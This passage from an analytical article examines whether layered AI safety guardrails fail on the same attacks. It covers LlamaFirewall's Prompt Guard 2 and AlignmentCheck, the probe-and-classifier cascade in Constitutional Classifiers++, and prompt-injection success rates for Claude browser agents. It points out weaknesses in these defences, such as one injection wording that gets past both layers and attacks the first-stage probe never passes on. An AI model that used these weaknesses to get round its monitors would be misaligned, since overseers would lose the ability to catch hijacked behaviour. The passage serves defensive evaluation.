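| None | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

A reader might multiply 7.53% by 2.89%, get 0.22%, and conclude that the guardrails fail together eight times as often as they should. That calculation counts the agents' own resistance twice. The right starting point is the 17.63% of attacks that worked with no guardrail:

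- Prompt Guard 2 let through 7.53 / 17.63, or 42.7% of them.
- AlignmentCheck let through 2.89 / 17.63, or 16.4% of them.
- If the two are independent, 17.63% × 0.427 × 0.164 ≈ 1.23% of attacks should succeed against both.

The published figure is 1.75%, about 1.4 times the prediction, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.16. Prompt Guard 2 stopped 57% of the attacks that succeeded with no guardrail, but only 39% of those that AlignmentCheck missed. Adding it was still worthwhile, because it reduced the share of tasks completed by less than half a percentage point.

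Both guardrails scanned the same recordings, so these four rates show how often the two failed together. They don't show how reliable the difference is, because the paper gives neither the number of recordings nor a confidence interval. If there were 1,000 attacked runs, about 176 attacks would have worked without a guardrail. If the guardrails failed independently, 12 of those would be expected to succeed against both, while the reported rates imply 17 or 18. That gap is close to what chance could produce. The ten models also worked on the same tasks and faced the same style of injection, so the recordings contain many near-duplicates.

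The rates also don't show what causes the overlap. It could come from attacks that are hard to detect in general, or from one or two models whose hijacked runs look normal to both guardrails. Combining the ten models could hide a stronger overlap within some of them. An outsider could check these possibilities with each guardrail's verdict on each recording, along with the recording's model and task.

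The recordings also cannot adapt to the defences. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark covers a narrow class of attacks and that an injection could target AlignmentCheck as well as the agent. To reduce this risk, they withhold tool results from AlignmentCheck and suggest scanning its input with Prompt Guard 2. An attacker who found wording that Prompt Guard 2 misses would then weaken both layers, and tests with ordinary attacks would not reveal this dependence.

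A convincing test would also take a lot of work. In the baseline, more than 82% of the attacks failed with no guardrail. At that rate, a tester who wants 3,000 working attacks has to make about 17,000.

Many published rates cannot be used even for this calculation. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested four defences for a system of six agents. Signing messages cut injection between agents by 91%, and sanitizing text at each boundary cut indirect injection by 78%. Limits on tools removed every way for an agent to gain extra privileges, and an anomaly detector caught 84% of injections that spread through the coordinating agent.

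Multiplying the shares of attacks that got through gives zero, but the overall success rate with all four defences was 4.2%, down from 31.2%. This gap is not evidence that the defences fail on the same attacks, because each share is for a different kind of attack.

### Complementary layers in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ presents evidence from jailbreaks that layers of defence can complement each other. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with two separate classifiers of different sizes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each system to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

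The larger classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. Averaging the larger classifier's score with the probe's gave the lowest attack success rate, while averaging the two classifiers' scores brought only a modest improvement. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference is probably due to the probe reading the model's activations while the classifiers read the text. Littlewood and Miller's model predicts this benefit from combining methods that have difficulty with different inputs.

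However, the correlation measures how similarly the systems rank all the exchanges, most of which a good classifier catches. Two systems could rank the easy attacks differently and still miss the same hard ones. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for each average using the test data, which inflates the results for every combination. Equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier, though.

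The two-layer formula does not describe the final system either. In that system, a probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of ordinary traffic to the classifier. The system then decides from a weighted average of both scores. An attack that the probe doesn't pass on never reaches the classifier. If the probe passed on 98% of attacks and the second stage caught 95% of those, the system would miss 6.9%, more than either stage's miss rate. In exchange, this design saves computing power and reduces false refusals.

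Data are also scarce in tests of the assembled systems. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious vulnerability when one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The intervals in the table are calculated as if attempts were independent, so they understate the uncertainty.

| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | 95% interval |
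|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 10 to 32 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 to 32 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the last system the most robust. It has the lowest rate, but a single vulnerability is too little evidence to show that it is better than the others. Some of the target questions and the rewards for attackers also changed between tests.

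### What developers disclose about injection

Anthropic has published prompt injection test results for Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, with and without added safeguards. The attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts per environment.

| Model | Model only | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
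| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards help every model. The table also allows a crude check of whether the safeguards and the model's own resistance fail together. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 cuts successful attacks by 42% when there are no safeguards. If the safeguards worked equally well on whatever attacks remained, the attack success rate with improved safeguards would fall by the same proportion, from 1.9% to 1.1%, but it fell only to 1.4%. With the old safeguards, the predicted rate is 6.3% and the measured rate is 7.6%.

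In both results, the attacks that beat the stronger model were also harder for the safeguards, which is the direction shared difficulty would produce. But each rate comes from only about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, many of them in the same environment, and chance could explain both gaps. The attacker may also have used different attacks in each condition.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards cut the attack success rate against a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, from 31.5% to 0.5% when the model could reason before acting. With reasoning switched off, no attack succeeded in any of 129 environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports no successful attacks against Claude Opus 5 across 129 scenarios.

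By the 3/n rule, seeing no successful attacks in 129 environments is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar ones. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Other disclosures reveal less about the layers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production. It reports injection results similar to or better than those for Opus 5. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers injection only through known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and gives a robustness score.

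None of these figures isolates the effect of a single safeguard. A fall from 31.5% to 0.5% could come from one excellent classifier and several redundant ones, or from several mediocre layers that catch different attacks. Outsiders could tell which explanation is right if developers published the following figures, with counts as well as percentages.

| System | Missing figures |
|---|---|
| LlamaFirewall | Number of distinct attacks; each guardrail's verdict on each recording |
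| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Number of harmful exchanges missed by the probe, by the classifier and by both, at fixed thresholds |
| Claude for Chrome and later Claude browser agents | Success of the same attacks against each safeguard alone and all together; number of distinct attacks |
| GPT-5.5 | Success of the same attacks with no safeguards, with each one alone and with all of them |
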